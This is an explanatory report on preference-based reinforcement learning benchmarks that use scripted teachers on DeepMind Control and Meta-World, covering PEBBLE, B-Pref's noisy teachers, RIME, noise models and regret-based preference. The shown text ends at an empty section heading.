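# What scripted-teacher benchmarks on DeepMind Control and Meta-World show about preference-based reinforcement learning

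## Training an agent from comparisons, and why a program stands in for the person

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent from judgements about which of two short clips of its behaviour is better. In reinforcement learning generally, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, and an engineer usually writes the function that computes the reward. That works well for a video game with a score. It is unclear how to compute a suitable reward from a robot's sensors for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the examples given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A simple approximation often produces an agent that scores well without doing what its designers wanted. People who can neither write the function nor demonstrate the movement can often still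 recognise the better of two attempts.

Researchers developed preference-based reinforcement learning for human teachers. But when they compare algorithms, they mostly take the judgements from a program that looks up the reward in a simulator, on tasks for which an engineer has already written a reward function. They do this because of how the training works and how many judgements it needs.

### The training loop

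This report uses five terms from reinforcement learning. The *state* is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. An *action* is what the agent does next, here a list of numbers, one for each motor. The *reward* is a single number the agent receives after each step. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. The *policy* is the rule, in practice a neural network, that picks an action in a given state.

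In the loop of Christiano and colleagues, the agent first acts under its current policy while the algorithm records its states and actions. The algorithm then cuts short segments from these recordings and pairs them. A teacher, which can be a person or a program, receives one pair, called a query, and returns a label indicating whether the first segment is better, the second is better, or the two are equal. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from all the labels so far to assign a reward to each state and action, so that preferred segments have higher total reward. The agent then improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's output in place of a reward function written by an engineer. The improved policy produces new behaviour, which supplies new queries, and the loop repeats.

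In the 2017 experiments, a segment lasted one or two seconds, and the human contractors could also declare a pair incomparable, in which case the algorithm dropped it. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short segments nearly as fast as single states, and that the segment comparisons were considerably more useful for training the reward model. The agent could train against the reward model for a long time between questions, so the teacher judged less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. Asking for comparisons throughout training also stopped the agent from exploiting the errors that a reward model trained only on early behaviour would make.

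An algorithm can choose its queries at random or try to pick informative ones. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different resamplings of the labels and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse.

### From labels to a reward

A label concerns a whole segment, whereas the agent needs a reward at every step. The bridge between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward model's output in state $s$ after action $a$, and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is

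$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The gap between two segments' summed rewards gives the odds that the teacher picks one over the other, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

The reward model's weights then change so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the teacher actually chose:

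$$L = -\sum \left( y_1 \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + y_2 \log P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \right)$$

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. The label $(y_1, y_2)$ is (1, 0) if the teacher prefers the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) if the teacher calls them equal.

In an example with two three-step segments, the reward model assigns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 to the steps of the first, a total of 2.5, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 to the steps of the second, a total of 1.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first segment is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the teacher does prefer the first, this pair adds −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to the loss. If the teacher prefers the second, it adds −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and the correction to the two totals is nearly three times as strong. An "equal" label adds 0.81 and moves the totals closer together.

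The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' total rewards. If the segments have the same length, adding 5 to the reward of every step would leave every prediction unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the zero point of the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent trained on it.

Small differences in predicted reward per step also add up. Over a segment of 50 steps, a common length in the later benchmarks, an average gap of 0.1 per step gives a total gap of 5 and a predicted probability above 99% that the higher-reward segment is preferred. One label in the other direction then produces a loss of about 5. Christiano and colleagues limited that loss to about 3 by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

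### PEBBLE and PrefPPO

In this loop, the agent's reward keeps changing because each new batch of labels alters the reward model. A movement that earned a high reward may later earn a low one. In 2017 the remedy was to use *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from behaviour that the current policy has just produced and then discard it. The agent therefore never learns from out-of-date rewards, but it needs a great deal of fresh experience.

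By contrast, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) is *off-policy*: it keeps past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them many times. It also has a phase of exploration before the first label and a way to keep the stored rewards up to date, both of which the 2017 method lacked. Most later methods build on PEBBLE.

Exploration comes first because an untrained policy moves at random. Clips of random twitching resemble each other, and a teacher can convey little by preferring one to another. For its first 10,000 steps the PEBBLE agent therefore ignores the task and tries to reach states unlike those it has already visited. Its reward in this phase is

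$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the *k*-th nearest neighbour of the current state among all the states in the replay buffer. If the agent has been somewhere similar many times, that neighbour lies close by and the reward is low; in unfamiliar territory it lies far away and the reward is high. Maximising this distance approximately maximises the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely they spread. The agent arrives at the first round of queries with a varied stock of movements to show.

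The underlying learning algorithm is soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy method that trains critic and actor networks together. The critic estimates the return from taking an action in a given state. The actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimated returns, with a bonus for varied choices. The critic learns from stored steps by comparing its estimate for each step with the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

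When the reward model changes, the rewards already stored in the replay buffer become outdated. Suppose that after the first round of labels, the model gives a reward of 0.6 to a lunge that ends in a fall, and after the second round it gives the same lunge −0.2. The buffer still holds the old 0.6, and the critic would go on learning from it. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step with the new model after each update. Lee, Smith and Abbeel call this relabelling, though it involves no new labels from the teacher.

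In a typical run on a simulated walking task with a budget of 1,400 labels, the algorithm pauses every 20,000 steps to select 140 pairs of 50-step segments, collect the labels, refit the reward model and relabel the buffer. Ten such sessions use up the budget, and the agent then continues training with a fixed reward model. The reward model is an ensemble of three small networks, and a squashing function keeps their outputs between −1 and 1. By default, PEBBLE selects the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to even odds.

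For comparison, Lee, Smith and Abbeel rebuilt the 2017 method around a newer on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and called the result Preference PPO, which later papers shorten to PrefPPO. In the 2017 version, Christiano and colleagues had used trust region policy optimisation for their robot tasks. PrefPPO has the same Bradley-Terry reward model and loss as PEBBLE, but it discards its stored experience after each round of learning, so it has no old rewards to correct. In some comparisons it also uses PEBBLE's exploration phase.

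### The two benchmark suites

The tasks come almost entirely from two public collections. The first is the DeepMind Control Suite, which Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) introduced as a standard set of continuous control problems. It runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. The two bodies that matter most here are the *walker* and the *quadruped*. The walker has two legs and moves in a flat, vertical plane, so it can go forwards and backwards but cannot fall sideways. Its policy takes in 24 numbers about its posture and motion and outputs 6, one per joint. The quadruped, which *dm_control* (2020) describes, moves in three dimensions and has three motors in each of its four legs, so its policy sets twelve numbers at every step.

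In the "walk" task, each body has to move forward at a certain speed while staying upright. The suite's own reward function, called the *true reward* below, scores this between 0 and 1 at every step. For the walker, it combines terms for an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward velocity. For the quadruped, according to *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), it multiplies an uprightness term by a forward-velocity term, so the agent cannot make up for lying on its back by moving fast. Each term equals 1 inside a target range and can shrink smoothly outside it, which gives the agent partial credit for a near miss. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the undiscounted return lies between 0 and 1,000 for every task in the benchmark. *dm_control* treats any return below 800 as clearly sub-optimal.

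Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm at a table. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) designed it for research on agents that learn many tasks at once, but preference-based studies usually train on one task at a time. In "Button Press" the arm has to push a button, and in "Sweep Into" it has to sweep a puck into a hole. The policy takes in 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, the objects and, where the task reveals it, the goal. It outputs four numbers, three for movement and one for the force of the gripper's fingers. The true reward runs from 0 to 10 per step and gives credit for stages such as reaching, grasping and placing an object, with 10 for a solved task.

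A sum of such partial credits is hard to interpret, because an arm that hovers near the puck for a whole episode collects some reward without completing the task. Yu and colleagues therefore defined a separate success test for each task, which typically requires the object to end up within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 cm. For Meta-World, most papers report the *success rate*, the share of episodes that pass this test, instead of the return.

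The test doesn't specify when the object has to be there. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) follows the original practice and counts an episode as a success if the condition holds at any moment. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) requires the condition to hold at the final step. An episode in which the arm knocks an object onto its target and then drags it off is a success only under the first rule.

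McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+* that a new set of rewards at some point overwrote Meta-World's original set without documentation. For the task of picking up a puck and placing it at a goal, the old function gave up to about 1,200 per step, while the new one gives at most 10. They argue that success rates from agents trained on different versions are not comparable. In preference-based work, the version also affects the labels, because they come from the same function. Lee, Smith and Abbeel describe the reward used in PEBBLE's experiments as new and normalised, which fits the later version.

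Both suites have stayed in use. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) test on both. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) learns from a fixed store of recorded behaviour but still tests on the walker and the quadruped.

### Why a program answers the queries

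None of these tasks needs a human teacher, since each already has a reward function. Researchers hide that function from the agent and give it to a *scripted teacher*, a program that picks whichever of two segments has the higher total true reward. Christiano and colleagues used such a program alongside their human contractors. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark designed for preference-based methods, uses only scripted teachers. Its four tasks are walking for the walker, walking for the quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into. *B-Pref* gives two reasons for not using human teachers.

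One reason to use a program is speed. The contractors of 2017 took three to five seconds to answer an average query. At that pace, 1,400 labels for a walking task take between 70 minutes and two hours, which is manageable, but B-Pref allows PEBBLE up to 20,000 labels in a run on Meta-World, or some 17 to 28 hours of uninterrupted judging. Because results vary from run to run, B-Pref repeats its main experiments ten times with different random seeds, which brings the total to 170 to 280 hours for one method on one task under one label budget. The runs can't easily share labels, because each agent produces its own clips and the queries are about its latest behaviour. The teacher therefore has to stay available throughout training. A program answers at once and costs almost nothing, so a researcher can try a dozen variants of an algorithm in the time a panel of annotators would need for one.

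The other reason for using a program is that its reward function can be used to score the trained agent. If a person teaches the quadruped to walk, we can't directly measure the reward that person attaches to each step and add it up, so we have to show people the behaviour and ask for their opinion. Lee, Smith and Abbeel acted as teachers themselves to train the quadruped to wave a front leg, a behaviour for which the suite has no reward, and they presented frames and videos with no score. If a known function generated the labels, an agent that has learned well should earn a high return on that same function. Dividing its return by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward gives a number that other laboratories can reproduce and try to beat.

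This second reason is harder to address, because more money or time would produce more human labels but not a function to score the result. Lee and colleagues did worry about the first substitution, of a program for a person. They considered it unrealistic for a teacher to always answer perfectly, so B-Pref includes versions of the program that make mistakes, skip queries or declare ties.

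## How a scripted teacher labels a comparison

B-Pref generates all its labels with one short program, SimTeacher. Five settings control the program's errors, and each of the benchmark's six teachers is a different combination of those settings.

### The SimTeacher algorithm

In the pseudocode of Lee and colleagues, the program works through four steps in a fixed order:

1. It adds up the true reward in each segment. If both sums are below a skip threshold, it returns no label, and the query drops out. This stands for a person who sees no trace of the desired behaviour in either clip and declines to compare them.
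2. If the two sums differ by less than an equal threshold, it returns a tie, (0.5, 0.5).
3. Otherwise it picks one of the segments at random, with odds that depend on their rewards.
4. With probability $\epsilon$ it reverses that pick, as a person might by accident.

The odds in step 3 come from this formula, in which $r$ is the true reward and $H$ the number of steps in a segment:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2; \beta, \gamma] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\right)}$$

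The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the program picks the segment with more reward. At $\beta = 0$ it picks either segment with equal probability, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ it always picks the one with the higher sum. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives the last step a weight of 1, the step before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. If both constants equal 1, the formula is the reward model's Bradley-Terry formula with the true reward in place of the learned one.

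The skip and equal tests use undiscounted sums, and the reversal in step 4 never affects a tie. If $p$ is the probability from the formula, the final label favours the first segment with probability $(1-\epsilon)p + \epsilon(1-p)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this probability stays between 0.1 and 0.9, however large the gap in reward.

Oracle, the teacher without errors, has an infinite $\beta$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ and both thresholds at zero. Each of the other five teachers changes one of these settings to isolate its effect. Stoc (for "stochastic") sets $\beta$ to 1, Myopic sets $\gamma$ to 0.9, and Mistake sets $\epsilon$ to 0.1. The paper's appendix lists 0 for Mistake, but this is evidently a typo, since the main text and the settings Lee and colleagues published with their code both have 0.1. Skip and Equal each raise one threshold.

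A fixed threshold would be strict in one environment and lax in another, because the true rewards differ in scale. Lee and colleagues therefore let it follow the agent's progress:

$$\delta = 0.1 \cdot \frac{H}{T} \cdot R_{\text{avg}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average true return. The agent earns $\frac{H}{T} R_{\text{avg}}$ per segment on average, and the threshold is a tenth of that. On the DeepMind Control Suite, with 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, the threshold is 0.5 for an agent with a return of 100 and 4.5 for an agent with a return of 900. Equal therefore allows larger gaps as the agent improves, while Skip rejects a pair only if both segments fall far below the agent's current average.

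### One pair through all six teachers

For example, two segments might each have four steps. In segment A, a walker strides well and then stumbles, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. In segment B, it stumbles and then recovers, with 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The rewards sum to 2.2 for A and 2.0 for B.

Oracle picks A. Stoc picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or about 0.55. Mistake picks A nine times in ten. Myopic multiplies the four rewards by 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which gives totals of 1.77 for A and 1.83 for B, so it always picks B. The distortion is greater with real 50-step segments, where the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight and the first 25 carry less than 7%.

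With an equal threshold of 0.5, the teacher would label the pair a tie, because the sums of 2.2 and 2.0 differ by only 0.2. B-Pref's own rule gives a smaller threshold here, 0.4 times the agent's average reward per step, so the pair becomes a tie only once the agent averages more than 0.5 per step. The skip threshold has the same value, which is always far below both sums, so the Skip teacher labels the pair and picks A.

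| Teacher | Change from Oracle | Answer | Answer with all rewards times ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | A | A |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | A with probability 0.55 | A with probability 0.88 |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A with probability 0.90 | A with probability 0.90 |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | A | A |
| Equal | equal threshold above 0 | tie, if the agent averages over 0.5 per step | tie, if the agent averages over 5 per step |
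| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | B | B |

Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change which behaviour is best, and Stoc is the only teacher whose labels it affects. Stoc's probability of picking A rises from 0.55 to 0.88, because its formula multiplies the rewards by $\beta$, so larger reward units have the same effect as a more rational teacher. The error rate at $\beta = 1$ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

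This matters for comparisons between the two suites. A 50-step segment on the DeepMind Control Suite has a total reward of at most 50, while B-Pref's 25-step segments on the later version of Meta-World can reach 250. If two segments differ by an average of 1% of the possible reward per step, their sums differ by 0.5 on the DeepMind Control Suite, and Stoc gives the wrong answer 38% of the time. On Meta-World, the sums differ by 2.5, and the error rate is 8%.

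Lee and colleagues adapt the skip and equal thresholds to the difference in scale, but they describe no such correction for Stoc. Both the paper and the published settings give $\beta = 1$ without distinguishing between tasks. If Stoc reduces an algorithm's performance less on one suite than on the other, the difference in reward scale may fully explain it. Stoc's error rate also changes during a run. While an agent can do little, all its segments earn little reward, so the gaps between them are small and many labels are close to random.

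### How agents fare under each teacher

Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and PrefPPO with these teachers on the four tasks. For each combination they plotted the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the ten runs. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most environments, and by a large margin on the robot arm. Both algorithms learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the quadruped, Skip and Equal produced better agents than the flawless Oracle.

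B-Pref's appendix shows these results as curves and bars without printing the values. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for PEBBLE trained with five of the six teachers. For the four teachers other than Mistake, it replaces Sweep Into with Hammer, a Meta-World task in which the arm drives in a nail. The table gives means and standard deviations, over five runs in the first four columns. The Mistake column averages ten runs at each of five error rates, up to 30%.

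| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, return | 877 ± 44 | 931 ± 18 | 904 ± 27 | 763 ± 166 | 692 ± 193 |
| Quadruped, return | 620 ± 194 | 743 ± 107 | 776 ± 66 | 623 ± 200 | 209 ± 107 |
| Button Press, success % | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 50 ± 30 |
| Hammer, success % | 37 ± 45 | 53 ± 34 | 55 ± 34 | 48 ± 40 | 26 ± 32 |

The damage from wrong labels depends heavily on the task. They reduce the walker's return by about a fifth and the quadruped's by two thirds. PEBBLE solves Button Press with any of the other four teachers, so that task can't distinguish between them. On the quadruped, Equal and Skip again do better than Oracle. With only five runs and a spread of almost 200 under Oracle, this would be weak evidence if B-Pref's ten runs had not shown the same advantage. The advantage may also depend on the algorithm. Cheng and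 colleagues also tested a PEBBLE variant called MRN, and with it Oracle gave the highest average on the quadruped, at 683, compared with 667 for Equal and 653 for Skip.

Stoc errs mostly when the two reward sums are close, while Mistake reverses one label in ten regardless of the gap. Mistake is therefore as likely to rank a fallen walker above one that is walking well as to misrank two similar gaits. Reversing a label when the gap is large has a large effect on training. If the reward model predicts a gap of 5 between two segments, a label that contradicts the prediction produces a gradient about 150 times as large as one that confirms it.

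Lee and colleagues tried a standard remedy, label smoothing, which replaces a target of 1 with 0.95 and a target of 0 with 0.05. This is similar to the correction Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Label smoothing made little difference on the walker with 500 labels from the Mistake teacher.

### Why a tie can be worth more than a correct choice

Equal can train a better agent than Oracle, which seems odd because Equal withholds the order of two segments and Oracle always gives it correctly. The reason may be that Oracle's labels leave out other information.

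Oracle prefers whichever segment earned more, however small the margin. From its label for the pair above, the reward model can learn that A earned more than B, which it could not learn from a tie. But Oracle would have given the same label if A had earned 2.01 or 4.0, so the label doesn't indicate the size of the gap. A tie would show that the gap is below the threshold.

When a label favours A, the loss keeps falling however wide the predicted gap becomes, whereas for a tie it is lowest at a gap of zero. Suppose that the reward model predicts a gap of 1 in A's favour when the true gap is only 0.2. Oracle's label pushes the predicted gap wider, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.27. A tie would narrow the gap, with a gradient of magnitude 0.23. A reward model can still recover the sizes of gaps from Oracle's labels, but only indirectly, by fitting many overlapping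 comparisons, and a budget of one or two thousand labels may not supply enough of them.

On this account, ties should help most where many pairs are nearly equal. The quadruped plausibly fits, because it earns very little reward while lying on its back, and Oracle will rank two such segments by a trivial difference in reward. This is a conjecture, since Lee and colleagues report the benefit but no experiment on its cause. They describe Skip as discarding queries with similar behaviours, but the algorithm tests for low reward, not similarity.

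Both kinds of answer also depend on information that no person has. SimTeacher uses the exact gap and the agent's average true return to decide whether a comparison is a tie or a preference. People judge ties by eye, and the crowd study discussed later covers how often they call ties with the walker.

### Filtering out random mistakes

After B-Pref, researchers began to design algorithms for teachers that make errors. Cheng and colleagues targeted Mistake because it hurt performance most consistently, and they reasoned that a method for the hard case would also work on easier ones. Their algorithm, RIME, extends PEBBLE with a filter meant to detect the reversed labels.

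The filter relies on a tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If the reward model has learned the pattern, a wrong label should stand out by its large loss. Suppose that the loss on correct labels never exceeds $\rho$. The model then gives the correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ on every pair, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong one. A wrong label therefore has a loss of at least

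$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, correct labels have a loss of at most 0.1 and wrong ones have a loss of at least 2.35, so a threshold between those values would separate them perfectly.

In practice the agent keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour, and correct labels for it can also have a large loss. RIME therefore adds a margin to the threshold, which starts at three standard deviations of the losses and later falls to one. It trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold. If the model gave a label a probability of less than one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label before training on it. It leaves out the remaining labels.

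PEBBLE's performance drops when it switches from free exploration to learning from labels, because the reward model is still untrained and the critic starts from scratch. RIME's second change reduces this drop by first training the reward model to imitate the exploration reward, so that the critic, policy and reward model all carry over.

Averaged over the five error rates, RIME reached a return of 838 on the walker, compared with 692 for PEBBLE, and 416 on the quadruped, compared with 209. Its success rate on Sweep Into was 52%, compared with 19%. The filter did not help on the cheetah, a two-legged runner, where RIME reached 602 and PEBBLE 605. Labeling errors also still hurt RIME. With a fixed budget of 500 labels on the walker, its return fell from 909 at an error rate of 10% to 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the budget at 30% raised it to 741.

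The same experiments cast doubt on some of the progress measured with Oracle. Cheng and colleagues included three successors of PEBBLE that aim to need fewer labels. SURF generates extra labels from the reward model's own predictions, RUNE rewards exploration where the reward model is uncertain, and MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic does. At low error rates, some of them matched or beat PEBBLE. Over all five rates, however, PEBBLE averaged 692 on the walker, compared with 584 for RUNE, 537 for MRN and 211 for SURF. The ranking of algorithms can thus depend on the choice of teacher.

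### Errors that depend on the behaviour

RIME's filter works if wrong labels contradict a pattern that the reward model has already learned. Random reversals often do, but a person's errors might not, for instance if two segments look alike or the important detail is hard to spot. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated teachers whose chance of error depends on the two segments, and compared them with random reversals at the same overall rate.

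Their types of noise differ in which labels they reverse:

- *Similarity noise* reverses labels for segments that lie close together. One version measures the distance between the raw recordings, another between compressed versions that a neural network produces.
- *Magnitude noise* depends on a chosen feature, here the force at the joints, and makes errors more likely when one segment has much more of it than the other.
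- *Uncertainty noise* reverses labels where the reward model predicts almost the same total for both segments.
- *Adversarial noise* chooses the wrong labels that RIME's filter is least likely to catch. It needs the true answers to do so and is purely hypothetical.
- *Hybrid noise* combines uncertainty with similarity or magnitude.

The filter can fail under uncertainty noise because, when the reward model assigns equal probability to both answers, wrong and correct labels have the same loss, 0.69, and no threshold on the loss can separate them. With 30% of the labels reversed on the cheetah, RIME reached a return of 473 under random reversals and 182 under uncertainty noise. With 40% reversed, the returns were 309 and 2. On the walker, however, RIME did better under uncertainty noise than under random reversals at 30%, with a return of 498 against 363.

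Noise based on similarity between the raw recordings was often less harmful. On the walker at 40% noise, RIME reached 360 with this type, against 120 with random reversals. Li and colleagues point out that similar recordings usually have similar rewards, so it matters little if the teacher confuses them. This is less true of similarity between the compressed versions, because two recordings can be close together in that form and still differ in reward.

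Across the walker, the cheetah and the quadruped, noise that depends on behaviour gave a lower average return than random reversals in 20 of 24 comparisons at a noise rate of 10%, 11 of 24 at 20%, and 18 of 24 at 30%. These counts overstate the precision of the finding, because each average rests on five runs and many of the differences are smaller than the spread. For the hybrid of uncertainty and magnitude, Li and colleagues also chose the weighting separately for each task and noise rate, which biases the comparison. The data do support the conclusion that an algorithm's tolerance of random reversals is a poor guide to its tolerance of other errors.

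They also make RIME's lead look less secure. At least one of PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE did better than RIME on most combinations of noise type and rate, in 94% of cases on the cheetah and 56% on the quadruped. Even with random reversals, the results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. On the walker, with a 30% error rate and a nominal budget of 1,000 labels, Li and colleagues report a return of 363 for RIME, while Cheng and colleagues reported 741.

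### One adversarial expert in four

The teachers so far are single programs, but large sets of labels usually come from several people. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) simulates four labellers, called experts, and gives each a separate share of the queries. Three follow SimTeacher's formula with $\beta = 1$. The fourth has $\beta = -1$, so it tends to prefer the segment with less reward.

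This one expert kept PEBBLE's success rate on Sweep Into near zero, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 100%. PEBBLE's performance also dropped sharply on the door-opening task. When the fourth expert instead answered at random ($\beta = 0$), every algorithm learned something on Sweep Into.

PEBBLE ignores who gave a label, so if the queries are shared out at random, the adversary has the same effect as random labelling errors. The probability that a label favours the first segment is $0.75p + 0.25(1-p)$, which is SimTeacher's formula with $\epsilon = 0.25$. Replacing the adversary with an expert who labels at random corresponds to $\epsilon = 0.125$. The collapse is therefore consistent with the Mistake results at high error rates, and the random expert has a milder effect partly because it produces half as many wrong labels on clear pairs.

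What changes is the available remedy. An expert who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right, provided that the algorithm knows which is which. The method of Hosseini and colleagues learns a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each expert $k$ together with the reward model, and predicts that expert's preference from the trust value times the predicted gap:

$$P_k[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k \Delta \hat R}}$$

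Here $\Delta \hat R$ is the first segment's predicted total reward minus the second's. Training raises $\alpha_k$ if an expert's labels agree with the reward model being learned, but if they consistently contradict it, $\alpha_k$ turns negative and each label is treated as the opposite preference. On Sweep Into with the adversary, this brought the success rate to about 85%, roughly twice that of RIME.

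Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value in the formula leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the labels alone are not enough to determine whether one expert is wrong or the other three are. The method starts with equal trust in every expert and a reward model that outputs zero, so the majority determines the initial direction. In a simplified simulation without an agent, the method found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, and in none of 200 runs with one reliable expert and three adversaries.

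### Evidence from human labels

Hosseini and colleagues used only simulated labels, and their study includes no measurement suggesting that a quarter of human annotators would systematically prefer worse behaviour. There is also little evidence for the other kinds of error. Lee and colleagues justify their teachers with everyday observations, such as that people are sometimes short-sighted or make accidental errors, and concede that possibly no single teacher matches real human behaviour exactly. They do not derive the 10% in Mistake or the 0.9 in Myopic from data. Li and colleagues leave to future user studies the question of how often non-experts make errors that depend on the behaviour.

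Li and colleagues used vision-language models, which take in images and text, instead of people to compare pictures from the simulator. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the smallest model gave the wrong answer 46% of the time. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were reversed at random at the same rate. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of pictures in which the pole leaned at almost the same angle, so they did little harm. With two larger models that made fewer errors, random reversals gave the better agent, though those comparisons rest on one run each. Whether human errors follow the same pattern is an open question.

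Cheng and colleagues collected human labels from five students with no background in robotics. The students compared clips of the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after being told only that it should learn to do backflips. Measured against a reward function that experts had written for the backflip, *RIME* reports an error rate of nearly 40% for the students, about four times that of B-Pref's Mistake teacher. RIME still learned to perform consecutive backflips from just 100 of these labels, and did significantly better than PEBBLE.

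If the students had made their errors at random, the agent should have learned very little from so few labels with so many errors. On the walker, RIME lost almost half its return at a random error rate of only 30%, even with five times as many labels. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the students' errors were less damaging than random ones. The students may have erred mostly on pairs that were nearly equal. Or they may have judged the clips by something other than the sum of the written reward, in which case part of the 40% would not be error.

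## Whether people compare behaviour by summed reward

Cheng and colleagues put their students' error rate at nearly 40% by judging their answers against a written reward function. B-Pref uses the same standard, since all its teachers start from the reward summed over the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead compare segments by how far each falls short of the best the agent could have done. If they are right, some of the answers counted as errors on the benchmarks correctly identify the segment that falls less short.

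### Regret as a rival to summed reward

Knox and colleagues call this shortfall *regret*. In a deterministic task, where an action in a given state always has the same result, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left( \sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \right)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the optimal value of a state, the largest return any policy could collect from there. The term in brackets is the reward collected in the segment plus the most the agent can still earn afterwards. Regret is zero if every action in the segment is optimal and positive otherwise. Knox and colleagues predict labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, but replace each summed reward with the negative of the regret.

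Suppose segment 1 starts in a state with value 10, earns 3 and ends in a state with value 4. Its regret is 10 − (3 + 4) = 3. Segment 2 starts in a state with value 6, earns 1 and ends in a state with value 5, so its regret is 6 − (1 + 5) = 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, summed reward gives a probability of 0.88 that segment 1 is preferred, while regret gives a probability of 0.95 that segment 2 is preferred. The agent in segment 1 earned more because it started in a better state, but it wasted part of that advantage.

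The two accounts probably also favour different clips in the walker example from the previous section. The oracle teacher picks A, which ends in a stumble, over B, which ends in a recovery. If the walker in B recovers about as fast as its starting posture allows, B has almost no regret, while the walker in A loses a good position. A person who picks B for that reason would look like a Myopic teacher or like someone who made a mistake.

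If chance affects the outcome, the two sides of the formula can differ, just as a lottery ticket can be a bad purchase even if it wins. Knox and colleagues therefore define regret in the general case by the decisions, as the sum of $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ over the segment, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The difference $A^* = Q^* - V^*$ is the *optimal advantage*, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

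They also prove that errorless labels based on summed reward, like the oracle teacher's, can fail to reveal the best action. Suppose an agent must choose between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. The teacher ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, so no number of these labels reveals the best action. Labels based on regret do reveal it, because the best actions always rank at the top. Random errors like the Stoc teacher's can help when labels compare summed reward, because how often the teacher gives each answer then depends on the size of the gap in reward.

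### The delivery-van experiment

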